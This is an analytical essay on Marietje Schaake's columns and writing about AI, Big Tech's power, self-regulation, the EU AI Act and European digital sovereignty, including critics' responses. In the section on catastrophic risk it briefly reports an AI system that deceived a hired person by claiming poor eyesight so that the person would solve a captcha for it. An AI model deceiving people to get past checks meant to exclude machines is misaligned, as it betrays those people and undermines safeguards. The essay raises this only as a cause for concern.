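# Marietje Schaake's Financial Times columns on AI and the power of technology companies

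## From the European Parliament to the column: democracy and dependence on technology companies, 2019 to 2022

Marietje Schaake (born 1978) is a Dutch former politician who writes about technology and democracy, most regularly in a column for the Financial Times. She entered the European Parliament in 2009 for the liberal party Democrats 66 and served two terms, until 2019. Her interest in technology rules grew out of foreign policy. In 2009, as Iranians protested against the re-election of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, her political group made her its spokesperson on Iran. As Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Policy Impact Spotlight* recounts, Iranian rights defenders who had fled to Turkey told her how the authorities tracked and censored dissent. The authorities relied partly on deep packet inspection, which lets whoever controls a network read, block or alter its traffic. Journalists then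 revealed that Western companies had sold and serviced many of these systems. Schaake concluded that "we couldn't simply trust the market" to make technology serve human rights. In December 2012 Parliament adopted her report on digital freedom in EU foreign policy, and in 2014 it backed her amendments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers treat all traffic alike. She also pushed for stricter controls on exports of surveillance technology.

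In 2018 Schaake lost the contest to lead her party's list for the next European elections and decided not to stand again. Stanford University then appointed her international policy director at its Cyber Policy Center and fellow at its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. She also became president of the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva organisation that helps victims of cyberattacks. The title of her 2024 book, *The Tech Coup*, is her term for the shift of governing power from democratic institutions to technology companies.

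### The column and its vocabulary

Schaake probably began her Financial Times column between September 2019 and October 2020. The biography accompanying her 2019 Vienna lecture, *Power of law or law of power?*, lists only a column in the Dutch newspaper NRC, and the Financial Times had an author page for her by October 2020. Biographies from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel and, in 2024, from Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) describe the column as monthly. This account relies on other people's quotations and summaries of the columns, and on what Schaake published or said elsewhere, rather than on their full text.

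Big Tech means the few largest technology companies, most of them American, that run widely used platforms, cloud services and AI systems. Self-regulation means that companies set and enforce the rules for their own products. An information asymmetry exists when a company knows much more about its systems than the governments and researchers who must judge them. Regulatory capture means that a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it oversees. Schaake described conditions that favour capture in the Vienna lecture. She said that technology companies hired more lobbyists when American authorities announced antitrust investigations, and that 75% of those lobbyists had previously worked on related issues in congressional offices.

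### Two worries in 2019

Schaake wrote for the Financial Times before she had a column there. On 16 January 2019, while still in Parliament, she published *Germany's data hack is a wake-up call to Europe*, after a hacker posted German politicians' private data online. The next day Bloomberg carried her article *Beware of tech companies playing government*. The first headline concerns weak defences against attackers, and the second concerns companies that take on the work of the state. Both subjects return in the column. Over the next two years she increasingly treats them in her writing as one problem, because the same companies build the systems, protect them and hold the records of what went wrong.

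The Vienna lecture, given that September, already contains most of the reasoning. Schaake said that private companies now build and protect the systems for tax collection, census-taking, healthcare and energy. People logging in to online services, she said, usually prove their identity through a credit card or social media company, and rarely with a public identity document. She argued that executives who had spent years avoiding regulation had in effect become regulators, because their design choices decide what billions of people see, though no electorate had given them that task.

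Her remedy at that point was the rule of law, by which she meant equality before the law, open rules and procedures, and a way to appeal and obtain redress. She wanted Europe to write these principles into its legislation and companies to adopt them in their terms of use, so she gave self-regulation a larger role than her later reputation would suggest. But she was already impatient with voluntary ethics codes. Europe had more than 120 sets of guidelines for AI, and she asked what would happen when someone broke them.

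### "Tech groups cannot be allowed to hide from scrutiny"

The earliest column on this theme with text available outside the newspaper appears as a long extract in the Living Library, an online collection on innovation in government. The extract is undated, but 2020 is the most likely year because the column shares much of its argument with a commentary from that year. Schaake (2020) published the commentary, *Trade secrets shouldn't shield tech companies' algorithms from oversight*, with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 4 May 2020.

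*Tech groups cannot be allowed to hide from scrutiny* opens with Schaake's claim that technology companies "have governments over a barrel". Her first examples are privately developed systems that governments use to keep traffic moving, match pupils with schools and anticipate drought from satellite and soil data. She then turns to elections, prompted by the long investigation into interference in the 2016 American presidential race. Companies build voter registries, voting machines and vote-counting tools, while social media companies sell advertising targeted at people based on their friends, interests, location and shopping.

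The argument from dependence runs in three steps, and her other writing of 2020 fills in each of them.

A government that wants to digitise a service usually buys the software instead of writing it, so "digitization often means privatization", as Schaake wrote in the Brookings commentary. In *How democracies can claim back power in the digital world* (Schaake, 2020), an essay for MIT Technology Review that September, she compared a road with a "smart city" system that watches cars and adjusts the traffic lights. The public gets the road that a construction company builds, but the company that builds the traffic system may keep the infrastructure, along with the insights and value from the data.

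The second step is a loss of transparency. Schaake writes in the column that democratic governments treat openness as the default, whereas companies resist disclosure and cite rules that protect trade secrets. She adds that some companies also invoke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to refuse scientists access to data for research, so a law meant to protect citizens and restrain companies ends up protecting the companies.

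Accountability is also lost, because companies promise that their AI will be fair, explainable and contestable, but outsiders can't test those promises without the underlying data and a benchmark. The people affected by the AI are no better able to check. In a June 2020 TechCrunch interview, *Marietje Schaake is 'very concerned about the future of democracy'* (Bade, 2020), Schaake asks how someone who suspects discrimination by an algorithm is supposed to find out. In the MIT Technology Review essay, she says that gaps in information, talent and computing power add up to a gap in power and accountability.

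Her requests are narrower than her rhetoric. In the column, she accepts that firms may keep proprietary information from their competitors, and asks lawmakers to clarify how far that protection reaches when democracy or the rule of law is at stake. She is more specific in the Brookings commentary, where she faults American and European trade secret laws for leaving unclear what happens to algorithms that companies build and governments use. She proposes letting the proper authorities inspect them, with closer scrutiny the more data a company processes and the more it affects the public interest. She compares this to Coca-Cola, since a regulator can assess how the drink affects people's health without publishing its recipe.

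### How well the argument from dependence holds

The second step has the best support. *Regulating Big Tech*, published by the London foreign policy institute Chatham House in June 2020, found governments poorly placed to understand how online companies hold and protect data, and therefore unable to tell easily which rules they need. Alex Engler reached much the same view in *Tech cannot be governed without access to its data*, also for Brookings, and wanted government agencies to have access to the industry's datasets. Three American law professors, Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, have since described the trade secrecy mechanism she had in mind. In *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (2025), they write that firms can use the protection to keep journalists, watchdogs and criminal defendants from learning about dangerous or biased conduct. They add that the protection exists because firms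 invest more readily in valuable information if they can keep it to themselves. The Coca-Cola comparison answers that concern as long as the regulator can keep the information confidential.

The first step of her argument needs more evidence. Schaake writes that "most governments" rely heavily on private infrastructure and AI, but she gives examples rather than a count. Buying a system does not by itself make a government dependent on the seller. A city that can change suppliers at the end of a contract, or run the software with its own staff, depends little on its vendor. To show dependence, one would want to know how long the contracts run, how many firms bid, what it costs to leave, and how often suppliers have refused public bodies' requests for information. Buying can also be the safer choice, since large cloud providers often protect data better than the organisations that hire them,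 and for less money. The 2016 election is an awkward example because it shows that companies held information the public needed, not that a government had lost control of a system it had bought.

The column also blurs two relationships between governments and technology companies. A ministry that orders software is a customer, and before it signs it can insist on audits, access to the code and ownership of the data. It has no such bargaining power over a social network's advertising system, which only legislation can control. The economist Luigi Zingales later raised a related question about Schaake's book in Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Can Democracy Coexist with Big Tech?*, asking whether everything that Big Tech does should go into one group. When the government is a customer, the obvious remedy is procurement, the rules by which governments buy, but the passages quoted from the 2020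 column do not mention it. In an October 2024 interview with GZERO Media, Schaake named procurement, along with regulation and investment, as a way to make companies more transparent.

Access alone would not close the gap, because secrecy is only one reason governments are ignorant. They also lack people who could make sense of the material. Schaake told Bade that companies have "armies of lawyers" while public authorities peek in from the outside. The companies may not fully understand their systems either. In the same interview, she doubted how many people inside them know what the systems are doing, and said that Google changes its search algorithm some 3,200 times a year, so any inspection of the code would soon be out of date. Changing trade secret law addresses only the secrecy. The other problems call for publicly employed engineers, computing power and continuous testing, which is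 closer to the real-time, independent monitoring that Stanford HAI's *Can Democracy Survive in a Digital World?* (2020) reports she wanted.

There is a separate dispute over who should inspect these systems. Schaake would have expert regulators examine what the public may not see. *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, agrees that open-government law falls short once governments use algorithms, but would base the new duties on direct participation and community control, and is wary of elite, technocratic oversight. On that view, a confidential inspection still keeps the information from the public. Schaake would presumably answer that an inspection with legal consequences is worth more than a disclosure few citizens can understand, which seems right for a voting machine or a fraud detection system. For a school-matching system,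 where the dispute is over what counts as a fair result, parents have a better claim to see the rules.

Governments are partly responsible for these problems as well as victims of them. *US and EU need a pro-democratic consensus on how to govern technology* (Hendrix, 2021) summarises an essay in which Schaake blames American and European leaders for failing to make companies develop services "without disrupting democracy or the rule of law". Some states eagerly buy the worst products. According to the Stanford profile, European export rules make it harder for authoritarian governments to buy surveillance technology from Europe but do little to stop Western governments from buying spyware such as Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner noticing. The same profile quotes a Financial Times column in which she supports American regulation of technology companies but warns, with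 the warrantless wiretapping after 9/11 in mind, that "government power must not be abused". This complicates the argument from dependence, because if the state can abuse what it learns, the access she demands has to go to bodies with some independence from the government of the day.

### Universities, Huawei and American companies in 2021

The next column whose subject is on record, *Data and Knowledge Must be Protected Against Cyber Attack*, applies the worry about dependence to knowledge. Stanford's summary of it is also undated, but says that two Amsterdam universities accepted research money from Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker, "last year". The Dutch education minister, Van Engelshoven (2020), answered parliamentary questions about that deal on 27 October 2020, which places the column in 2021. The money went to the DREAMS Lab, a joint AI project of the University of Amsterdam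 and the Free University of Amsterdam. NATO Review's *Knowledge security* puts the funding at 3.5 million euros over four years.

According to Stanford's summary, Schaake argues that states too often use outdated criteria to decide what to protect as critical infrastructure. Members of parliament raised an example when they asked the Dutch minister why the Netherlands had partly barred Huawei from critical 5G infrastructure, on the advice of the intelligence services among others, yet let it work with universities. The country protected phone networks but not a laboratory that studies internet search, though the laboratory's results might matter as much in ten years. Schaake's argument implies that states should also protect universities and their knowledge.

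The example supports the claim about criteria better than the one in the headline. Accepting a research grant is different from suffering a break-in, and the funding by itself is no evidence of theft or interference. Both involve risks that universities had largely been left to judge for themselves, and Dutch politicians later lost patience with this arrangement. Ad Valvas, the Free University's independent news site, reported a parliamentary debate held after Chinese funding had discredited a human rights centre at the same university. One member called the institutions' capacity to clean up after themselves insufficient, which is the same objection to self-regulation applied to universities. The minister, Dijkgraaf, promised binding commitments.

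In October 2021 Schaake turned to the American companies in *US tech needs to do a great deal better when it comes to democracy* (Schaake, 2021). The Benton Institute, which follows communications policy in the United States, listed the column in its digest of 6 October. Her reasons for making this criticism in these years are easiest to follow in her other work. The year before, she had told Bade that the United States should stop being "allergic to regulation" and should press technology companies to choose whether to stand with democracy and the rule of law or accommodate governments that demand source code or compromises on human rights.

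Her larger proposal was for democracies to write the rules together. In the MIT Technology Review essay, which Democracy Digest's *How democracies can reclaim power* summarises, she imagined a coalition that would limit political advertising targeted by religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, require a paper backup for every electronic vote, and impose sanctions on anyone who interfered in a member's election. The paper backup is the most convincing item, since it lets officials check a result without trusting the manufacturer or reading its code. She also suggested a common definition of free expression, which looks much harder to achieve because she had in mind something like the European approach, with exceptions for hate speech, and the American constitution protects much speech that European law forbids.

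In *Democratic Source Code for a New U.S.-EU Tech Alliance*, written weeks after Joe Biden's election, Schaake and Barker (2020) called for a transatlantic technology and trade council led by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris. It would work on data, cybersecurity and the regulation of new technologies. They counted on American opinion moving towards Europe's. They also noted that the EU had begun to seek digital sovereignty, a state's ability to decide about the technology it depends on without coercion from abroad, partly out of fear that Washington might one day exploit Europe's dependence.

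## Who should write the rules for AI, 2023 and 2024

Schaake was already writing about AI when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In July 2022, she and the economist Mariana Mazzucato had published a working paper, *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*. She told the Rockefeller Foundation in August 2023 that people who now talk about AI are "still really talking about algorithms", and algorithms that outsiders can't inspect had been her theme since 2020. ChatGPT changed the politics around her subject because it arrived while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, adopted in 2024, and reopened the question of whom that law should bind.

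The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It would ban a few applications, put strict rules on "high-risk" ones and leave most alone. ChatGPT has no single use, so it fitted this scheme badly. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how the European Parliament responded. In March 2023 the two members steering the law through Parliament proposed to treat systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would catch many activities "that are not risky at all". By June Parliament had settled on lighter duties for the makers of "foundation models", large models that other developers adapt to many tasks.

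Microsoft and OpenAI wanted the law to regulate applications of AI models, which would have left most duties with the businesses that use the models. In November, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that companies regulate the models themselves. In *Regression to self-regulation means the EU AI Act will fail*, Shrishak (2023) saw this as a threat to the law's protection of fundamental rights. The final law still put significant duties on the makers of general models that carry "systemic risk" (Fortune, 2025).

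### National security as a reason to regulate

While Europe debated the AI Act, Schaake wrote about Washington's reasons for regulating technology. The Benton Institute (2023) listed her column *National security is teaching the US to love tech controls* on 22 March. Her warning about wiretapping after 9/11 probably comes from this column, since the subject and date both fit. In the same passage, she insists that measures designed for national security "must also pass the democracy test". She told the Stanford Cyber Policy Center that Europeans regulate technology to protect fundamental rights, while in the United States "what typically moves the needle" is national security or concern about China.

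Five days after that listing, President Biden prohibited the federal government from using commercial spyware in its operations. Schaake called the order a "fantastic first step", although it didn't cover spyware that governments build themselves. In *Resisting the Tech Coup*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), she judged it much more far-reaching than anything the EU had done. She also said she doesn't dismiss the security motive, because worry about China is one of the few things that unites Republicans and Democrats, so Congress can act on it when it can't agree on privacy or civil liberties.

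The same motive can also work against regulation. Lawfare describes technology executives warning that rules and antitrust cases would slow American AI companies in a race with China, and attributes the Trump administration's repeal of Biden's 2023 order on AI largely to that argument. Schaake had feared that security would justify too much state power, but her democracy test also applies when security is used to justify leaving companies alone.

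### The case against self-regulation

Another of Schaake's 2023 columns is titled *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*. She gave her reasons for that view in interviews, and most of those reasons concern Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had urged the American Congress to regulate AI that May. In GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat*, published in November, she said Altman had cleverly presented himself to Congress as an ally and got a much friendlier reception than Mark Zuckerberg ever did. Members even asked him how they should regulate AI, which prompted the comparison in the title. She wanted politicians to consult many more experts, as well as the people AI affects.

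Schaake also distrusted Altman's calls for European regulation. She told the Rockefeller Foundation that they were "calculated, and not necessarily genuine", and predicted that he would announce OpenAI's departure from Europe once there was a tangible proposal. By the time the interview appeared, Altman had said that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He then withdrew the threat. According to a later essay in Tech Policy Press, Altman was lobbying against a minor safety provision in SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, within fifteen months of telling Congress that regulation was "essential".

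This record fits her suspicion but doesn't prove it. A chief executive can sincerely want some regulation and still oppose a particular clause, and the threat to leave Europe was conditional. Schaake made a better point in the same interviews when she said that "regulation" in general means almost nothing until someone names the objectives, the trade-offs and the means of enforcement. By that standard, politicians should have given Altman's endorsement little weight even if he was sincere.

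Her broader case against self-regulation rests on legitimacy and incentives. Her example was OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". Microsoft, the main investor, and about 700 of the 770 employees pressed for his return, and within days he was reinstated and several directors left. Schaake noted that the board and the management seemed to disagree about how the next generation of models would affect society. She argued that public research and public policy should settle which risks are acceptable, because companies compete too fiercely to weigh everyone else's interests. Lawmakers drew a similar lesson in *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023), a Reuters story published by Fortune.

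OpenAI is a useful test of self-regulation because its formal safeguards were unusually strong. Its board had a mandate to serve the public and the power to remove the chief executive on those grounds, which few companies' boards have. When the board used that power, opposition from the staff and the largest investor defeated it in less than a week. Schaake also saw a risk that the failure might discredit the idea of giving investors less power. The episode shows how little a formal mandate can do without outside enforcement, though one boardroom fight can't show that internal checks never work.

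Meeting records suggest that industry had the most access to lawmakers during the European negotiations. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023, up to mid-October, and found that 185 were with companies or trade associations. Of 97 meetings held by senior Commission officials, 84 were with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Microsoft asked governments to remove "references to independent experts" from the duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes Parliament's retreat from the high-risk label to this lobbying.

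Counts of meetings measure access, though, which is weaker evidence of influence than the campaigners suggest. Voss had a reasoned objection to the label. France wanted lighter rules partly to protect Mistral, a French start-up. Some of the pressure for self-regulation therefore came from elected governments pursuing what they saw as the national interest, which fits poorly with the idea of a contest between democracy and companies.

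Companies also argue that the technology is too complicated for the state to regulate. In *Can We Govern AI?*, an April 2023 episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Schaake replied that chemicals, finance and food are complicated too, and that regulation of them mostly works. She conceded that AI is harder in some respects, because companies keep the data to themselves and the product changes constantly and differs between users. She was also scornful of weak penalties, arguing that a $3 billion fine is a cost of doing business for a company worth $200 billion.

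### Transparency before regulation

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center dates *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency* to October 2023. The title continues her earlier argument about information asymmetry, which a new index supported that month. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton rated ten leading foundation models on how much their developers disclose, and Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023) called the result "damning". In her interviews that year, Schaake traced the problem to the concentration of data and computing power in a few companies, which keeps academics and journalists from investigating AI systems. Engineers at these companies had also confirmed her earlier doubt about how well insiders understand the products.

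Critics of disclosure rules doubt that they achieve much. A May 2023 essay in Tech Policy Press explains that governments like them because they are cheap and leave citizens and markets to punish bad conduct. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites work by Guha and colleagues, who argue that disclosure requirements may be easy to adopt and still give consumers no protection they can act on. This objection applies less to Schaake's version, because she wants access for regulators and researchers who can act on what they learn.

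The column's title puts transparency before regulation, and that order is more doubtful. If regulation had to wait for transparency, a company could delay the rules by staying secretive. Legislators can ban a use of AI, or make developers pay for the damage their models cause, without first seeing inside the models.

### Her view of catastrophic risk

In 2023 prominent researchers and executives warned that AI might escape human control or even end humanity. Schaake set out her view most fully in *AI bedreigt de democratie* (2023) ("AI threatens democracy"), an interview by Maarten van Rossem and Mirjam Janssen that his Dutch magazine *Maarten!* put online in December. She said she was not one of the alarmists who fear doomsday scenarios. Asked for a concrete worry, she named AI's impact on democracy. She had already told the Rockefeller Foundation that she was not in the "existential risk"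 school but saw "a lot of reason for concern".

Schaake described the fear fairly, as one of systems so fixed on a goal that they ignore what people would take for granted, and she never said that the warnings were false. Her example was an AI system that hired a person online to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out computers, by claiming that it had poor eyesight. She was troubled that serious people were making alarming claims that nobody outside the companies could check. Independent verification would help with either danger, so in practice she could work with people who feared catastrophe. They would differ over what to do without it, because someone who expects a disaster has more reason to halt development first and study it later.

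She repeated to Van Rossem her old question of how anyone can detect discrimination by an algorithm, and cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of harm to democracy that had already happened. She said the government had trusted algorithms more or less blindly. Voters eventually held politicians responsible, while the companies faced few or no consequences.

Schaake wanted global oversight of AI and, through Stanford, supported a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which would give American academics the data and computing power they need to study large models. By March 2024, as Project Syndicate noted, she sat on the executive committee of the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

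### *The Tech Coup*

Princeton University Press published Schaake's book *The Tech Coup* in September 2024. The coup involves companies ranging from social networks and chip makers to small spyware firms. She described the mechanism to Hendrix as a downward spiral in which a government outsources a task and loses the knowledge needed to perform it. Companies then tell officials that the officials understand too little about technology and should buy the next product. This connects the dependence she had described in 2020 with the lobbying she attacked in 2023, since officials who no longer understand their own systems will ask the suppliers how to regulate them. In *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI*, she told Albergotti (2024) that a government that asks companies what to do next is "an illustration of the tech coup".

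She blames governments at least as much as companies, which in her view have simply taken the space they were given. Her remedies are therefore mostly tasks for the state. Futurepolis' *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check* lists them:

- Ban or severely restrict spyware, data brokers, facial recognition and cryptocurrency.
- Require notice whenever an organisation uses AI, and disclosure of a technology project's investors and environmental impact.
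- Apply the same public oversight to companies that do the government's work as to the government itself.
- Write transparency, privacy and accountability into government contracts.
- Rebuild technical expertise within government, and regulate the most important technology firms more strictly, as happens with large banks.
- Build publicly owned digital services, a court for cyberattacks between states and a global body for technology policy.
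- Write laws around general principles, and give enforcers more discretion and money.

The list does not include breaking up Big Tech. Schaake told Futurepolis that competition law already allows this, and she considers antitrust an economic tool that addresses harms to democracy only indirectly. She thinks the EU's recent technology laws are steps in the right direction, but that none of them deals adequately with the companies' power. She expected to wait five to ten years to learn whether the laws worked.

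The book's interviewers pressed her hardest on leverage, innovation and trust in government. Futurepolis pointed out that Microsoft earned about $500 million from American federal contracts in the 2023 fiscal year, roughly 0.2% of its revenue, and that the government can hardly manage without its services. Schaake replied that governments can still rewrite the contracts. She proposed a "three strikes" rule (explained further in Project Syndicate's *Marietje Schaake Says More…*), under which a supplier loses access to government contracts after repeated negligence or discrimination. She called Microsoft "very eligible" for this penalty, but a government can't credibly threaten to drop an indispensable supplier until it has another, so the rule depends on the public alternatives elsewhere in her list. She also suggested model contracts for schools, libraries and hospitals, a more modest proposal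 that is easier to carry out.

Schaake recommends the precautionary principle for AI, which calls for more research before releasing something whose effects are unknown. In Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2024), Luigi Zingales asked whether she would have held back new vaccines for twenty or thirty years. He said that Europe had fallen behind by preferring precaution to liability, the American practice of releasing a product and paying for the damage. Schaake told Futurepolis that Europe lacked a Silicon Valley and easy access to capital long before it regulated technology. That is a good answer to the claim that regulation caused the gap, though it doesn't settle whether new rules widen it. She also asked Zingales and his co-host Bethany McLean whether it would be so bad "if innovation suffers but democracy wins". McLean liked the question, but Zingales found Schaake's answers on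 innovation unpersuasive. He cited stem-cell research as a counterexample, because elected American presidents restricted it without, in his view, making society better off.

### Who would capture the regulator

Zingales's deeper objection is that Schaake trusts agencies too much. He argued that lobbyists can easily capture an agency, but not parents who are angry about what social media does to their children. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, develops the point for AI. Like Schaake, he starts from the premise that companies know more than regulators, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that this gap will make it hard for a regulator not to defer to the companies, even without corruption. He worries even more about lobbying by doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who all stand to lose from AI. A central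 regulator would give them one place to press for rules that slow AI down, such as requiring a licensed professional to review its work. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open.

Ball adds that governments adopt new technology slowly and fund regulators poorly. His example is the American bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. It has support from both parties but relies on outdated computer systems. He proposes that governments license several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over what their users do with the models. The idea builds on *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which also rejects reliance on self-regulation but proposes that governments require companies to buy oversight from a private regulator. At the time, Hadfield held posts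 at OpenAI and the University of Toronto, and Clark worked at Anthropic, another AI developer.

Schaake's interviews suggest how she might reply. She argues that voters can reverse a bad rule made by an accountable institution but have no such power over a company's decision. She doesn't claim that democratic rules will be good, and told Zingales that there are never guarantees. She could add that private certifiers would have a reason to be lenient, because they would depend on the developers for business. Ball provides safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, but the government would still have to supervise them, which would require much of the expertise he says it lacks. Schaake would give parliaments a permanent office of independent technology experts, modelled on the legal services that many already have, so that they depend less on lobbyists.

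That office would help the legislators who write the laws more than the officials who enforce them, and enforcement is where her programme is most open to capture by companies. She wants short laws that set out principles and give enforcers wide discretion, so that the laws don't go out of date with each new technology. The more an agency can decide for itself, the more a company gains by influencing it. Her proposal to review each law every four years or so would expose some of the damage, but only after it had been done.

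### A survey of European experts

Some European specialists share Schaake's distrust of self-regulation. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi in mid-2024, questioning a panel in successive rounds to bring out its disagreements and the reasons for them. They invited 203 people and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 complete responses in the second, from 29 people in total. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one answered the second.

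In the second round, 80% of respondents disagreed that EU policy should keep relying on industry self-regulation, and 10% agreed. One respondent said the approach had already failed in Britain, where developers had promised early access to their models for testing but not provided it. In the first round, 55% named concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, ahead of disinformation at 46% and algorithmic discrimination at 41%. Several respondents, like Schaake, worried more about the coming years than about long-term existential risk. They were less hopeful about her work at the UN, which scored considerably lower than other forums for global cooperation.

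In a panel this small, 80% is about sixteen people and 55% is twelve. About one in seven of those invited took part, and they may have held stronger views than those who ignored the email. The panel included almost no one from industry, which matters most for the question about self-regulation, as Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. The figures therefore can't show how common these opinions are among European experts, let alone whether self-regulation works. A Policy Delphi is better at collecting reasons, and the panel's main one was that it expected the AI Act's future to depend on whether the authorities have enough money and staff to enforce it. Schaake had been saying the same about European technology law for years.

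The question also defined self-regulation broadly, to include technical standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice for general-purpose models. Fortune reported that by March 2025 Schaake was one of the outside experts drafting such a code under the AI Act. Independent experts wrote that code for a public authority, the EU's AI Office, so it differs from rules that companies write and police alone. A respondent could therefore have rejected the survey's statement and still welcomed the code.

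## Trump's second term and Europe's dependence on American technology, 2025 and 2026

Until 2024, Schaake mostly complained that technology companies had escaped the control of democratic governments. After Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, she began to warn that the companies and the American government were acting together. She made this argument in a Financial Times column that February, the week European leaders held an emergency summit on defence and Ukraine. The American journalist Jesse Singal quotes and attacks several passages from the column in *The Technology Cope Is A Bad Idea In Europe, Too*.

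Vice President J.D. Vance told the Munich Security Conference that attacks on free speech inside the EU were a bigger threat than China or Russia. Soon afterwards, Schaake wrote that the technology companies supporting Trump "have aligned themselves as anti-European forces", and that Europe's leaders should start treating them as "adversarial powers". She wanted Europe to "strategically decouple" from companies that are "seeking confrontation" and from those "vulnerable to being weaponised by Washington". The US government can order a company in the second group to stop serving a European customer, even if the company's leaders have nothing against the EU.

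Singal calls this "a myopic but seductive worldview". He shared her alarm at Trump's treatment of Ukraine and at the success of the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), which had just come second in the German election. But he regards such events as fundamentally normal politics, though frightening, and thinks Schaake blames technology for them. He compares her to the American liberals who blamed Trump's first victory on misinformation, a habit the commentator Matt Yglesias named "the misinformation cope".

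Schaake gave her best answer to this kind of objection that October, though she wasn't replying to Singal. In the Brookings podcast *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (Radsch and Schaake, 2025), she and Radsch discussed what her book had meant by a coup. Schaake said that people who hear "technology and democracy" tend to think of disinformation, which she considers important but only part of a "much more systemic, wider problem" that includes infrastructure and cybersecurity. Singal's objection doesn't address that wider problem, because a ministry that keeps its records with an American cloud provider depends on that provider no matter who wins the next election or why people voted as they did.

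It does apply to other things she said in the same conversation. The Digital Services Act is the EU law on how platforms must deal with illegal content and threats to elections. Schaake suggested that Washington fights it probably because social media are a way to influence populations, and she gave X and the German election as an example. Musk openly backed the AfD, and Germans had good reason to object to a foreign platform owner campaigning in their election. But Schaake offered no evidence that his support changed many votes, so the AfD's result still has to be explained by ordinary politics, as Singal prefers.

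### The loss of an American partner

In the book, Schaake still hoped to find allies in the United States for democratic rules on technology. In October 2025, she told Radsch that the country was "no longer participating" and that the transatlantic relationship as Europeans had known it was "done". This overturned the plan she and Barker had published in 2020, which relied on a joint council with Washington.

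Radsch asked how much had really changed, since the Obama administration had also brought technology companies into government and promoted trade rules that protected them. Schaake answered that the companies were smaller then, and that people had associated them with a promise of more democracy. Now, she said, they allied openly with the administration. Companies asked the president for help against European antitrust fines, and Sam Altman, who had once called for AI regulation, was "so happy" with an administration that opposed it. She also said that dependence on American technology "was never really a topic" before. That contradicts her earlier essay with Barker, which reported European fears that Washington might exploit this dependence, though more Europeans shared those fears by 2025.

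Radsch also recalled that she and Schaake used to distrust the idea of digital sovereignty because authoritarian states invoked it to control information. Schaake replied that the same legal control over companies has very different consequences for journalists and activists in the EU, where a charter protects their fundamental rights. The distinction is fair, but Schaake probably shouldn't rely on it too heavily, since she has herself complained about Western governments buying spyware.

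### Security before competitiveness

Schaake made her fullest case for digital sovereignty in *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle*, published by Social Europe in April 2025. She wrote it with Max von Thun, who directs European work at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group. They argued against the European Commission's new emphasis on competitiveness, which followed a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi attributed much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to its weak technology sector.

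Schaake and von Thun accept that the sector is weak but object to deregulation as the remedy. They think it exposes policymakers to lobbying and will help established giants more than start-ups. The second claim is less obvious than they make it sound, since a large company can usually bear the cost of complicated rules more easily than a small one. It is convincing for the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, so weakening it would mainly benefit them. It is harder to defend for the GDPR, which also binds small companies.

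They rank security, resilience and self-determination above competitiveness because a supplier can make demands of those who depend on it. The United States could restrict Europe's access to advanced chips, or American companies could make cloud computing conditional on lenient European regulation. An economy that grew by relying on these suppliers would be richer but easier to coerce. They write that a "competitive" economy "holds little value" if Europe sacrifices its security, civil liberties or democratic values to achieve it.

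Schaake and von Thun then say that Europe "doesn't have to choose", because strong enforcement of competition law would both restrain Big Tech and make room for European companies. Sometimes it would, but the two aims also conflict, and a ranking only matters when they do. Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, a paper for the Centre for European Reform, points out that many European technology services can't match their American equivalents in functions or value for money. Businesses pushed into buying them may become less competitive. By their own ranking, Schaake and von Thun should accept some of that loss, but they don't say how much.

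Schaake and von Thun call the Eurostack, a proposal for European-controlled digital infrastructure from chips to cloud services and AI, "a key step in defending Europe's ability to act independently". They want it to give Europe alternatives to Big Tech's infrastructure, but leave its design and budget to others. In *Building Europe's technological sovereignty*, Hullin (2026) cites a cost estimate of about €300 billion over a decade from a feasibility study he worked on, and thinks it may be too low. EuroStack is also the name of a group of European technology executives who, according to Meyers, increasingly argue that Europe should keep more of the economic value of digital technology. The name is therefore used for both Schaake and von Thun's first aim, independence, and their second, keeping more of that value in Europe.

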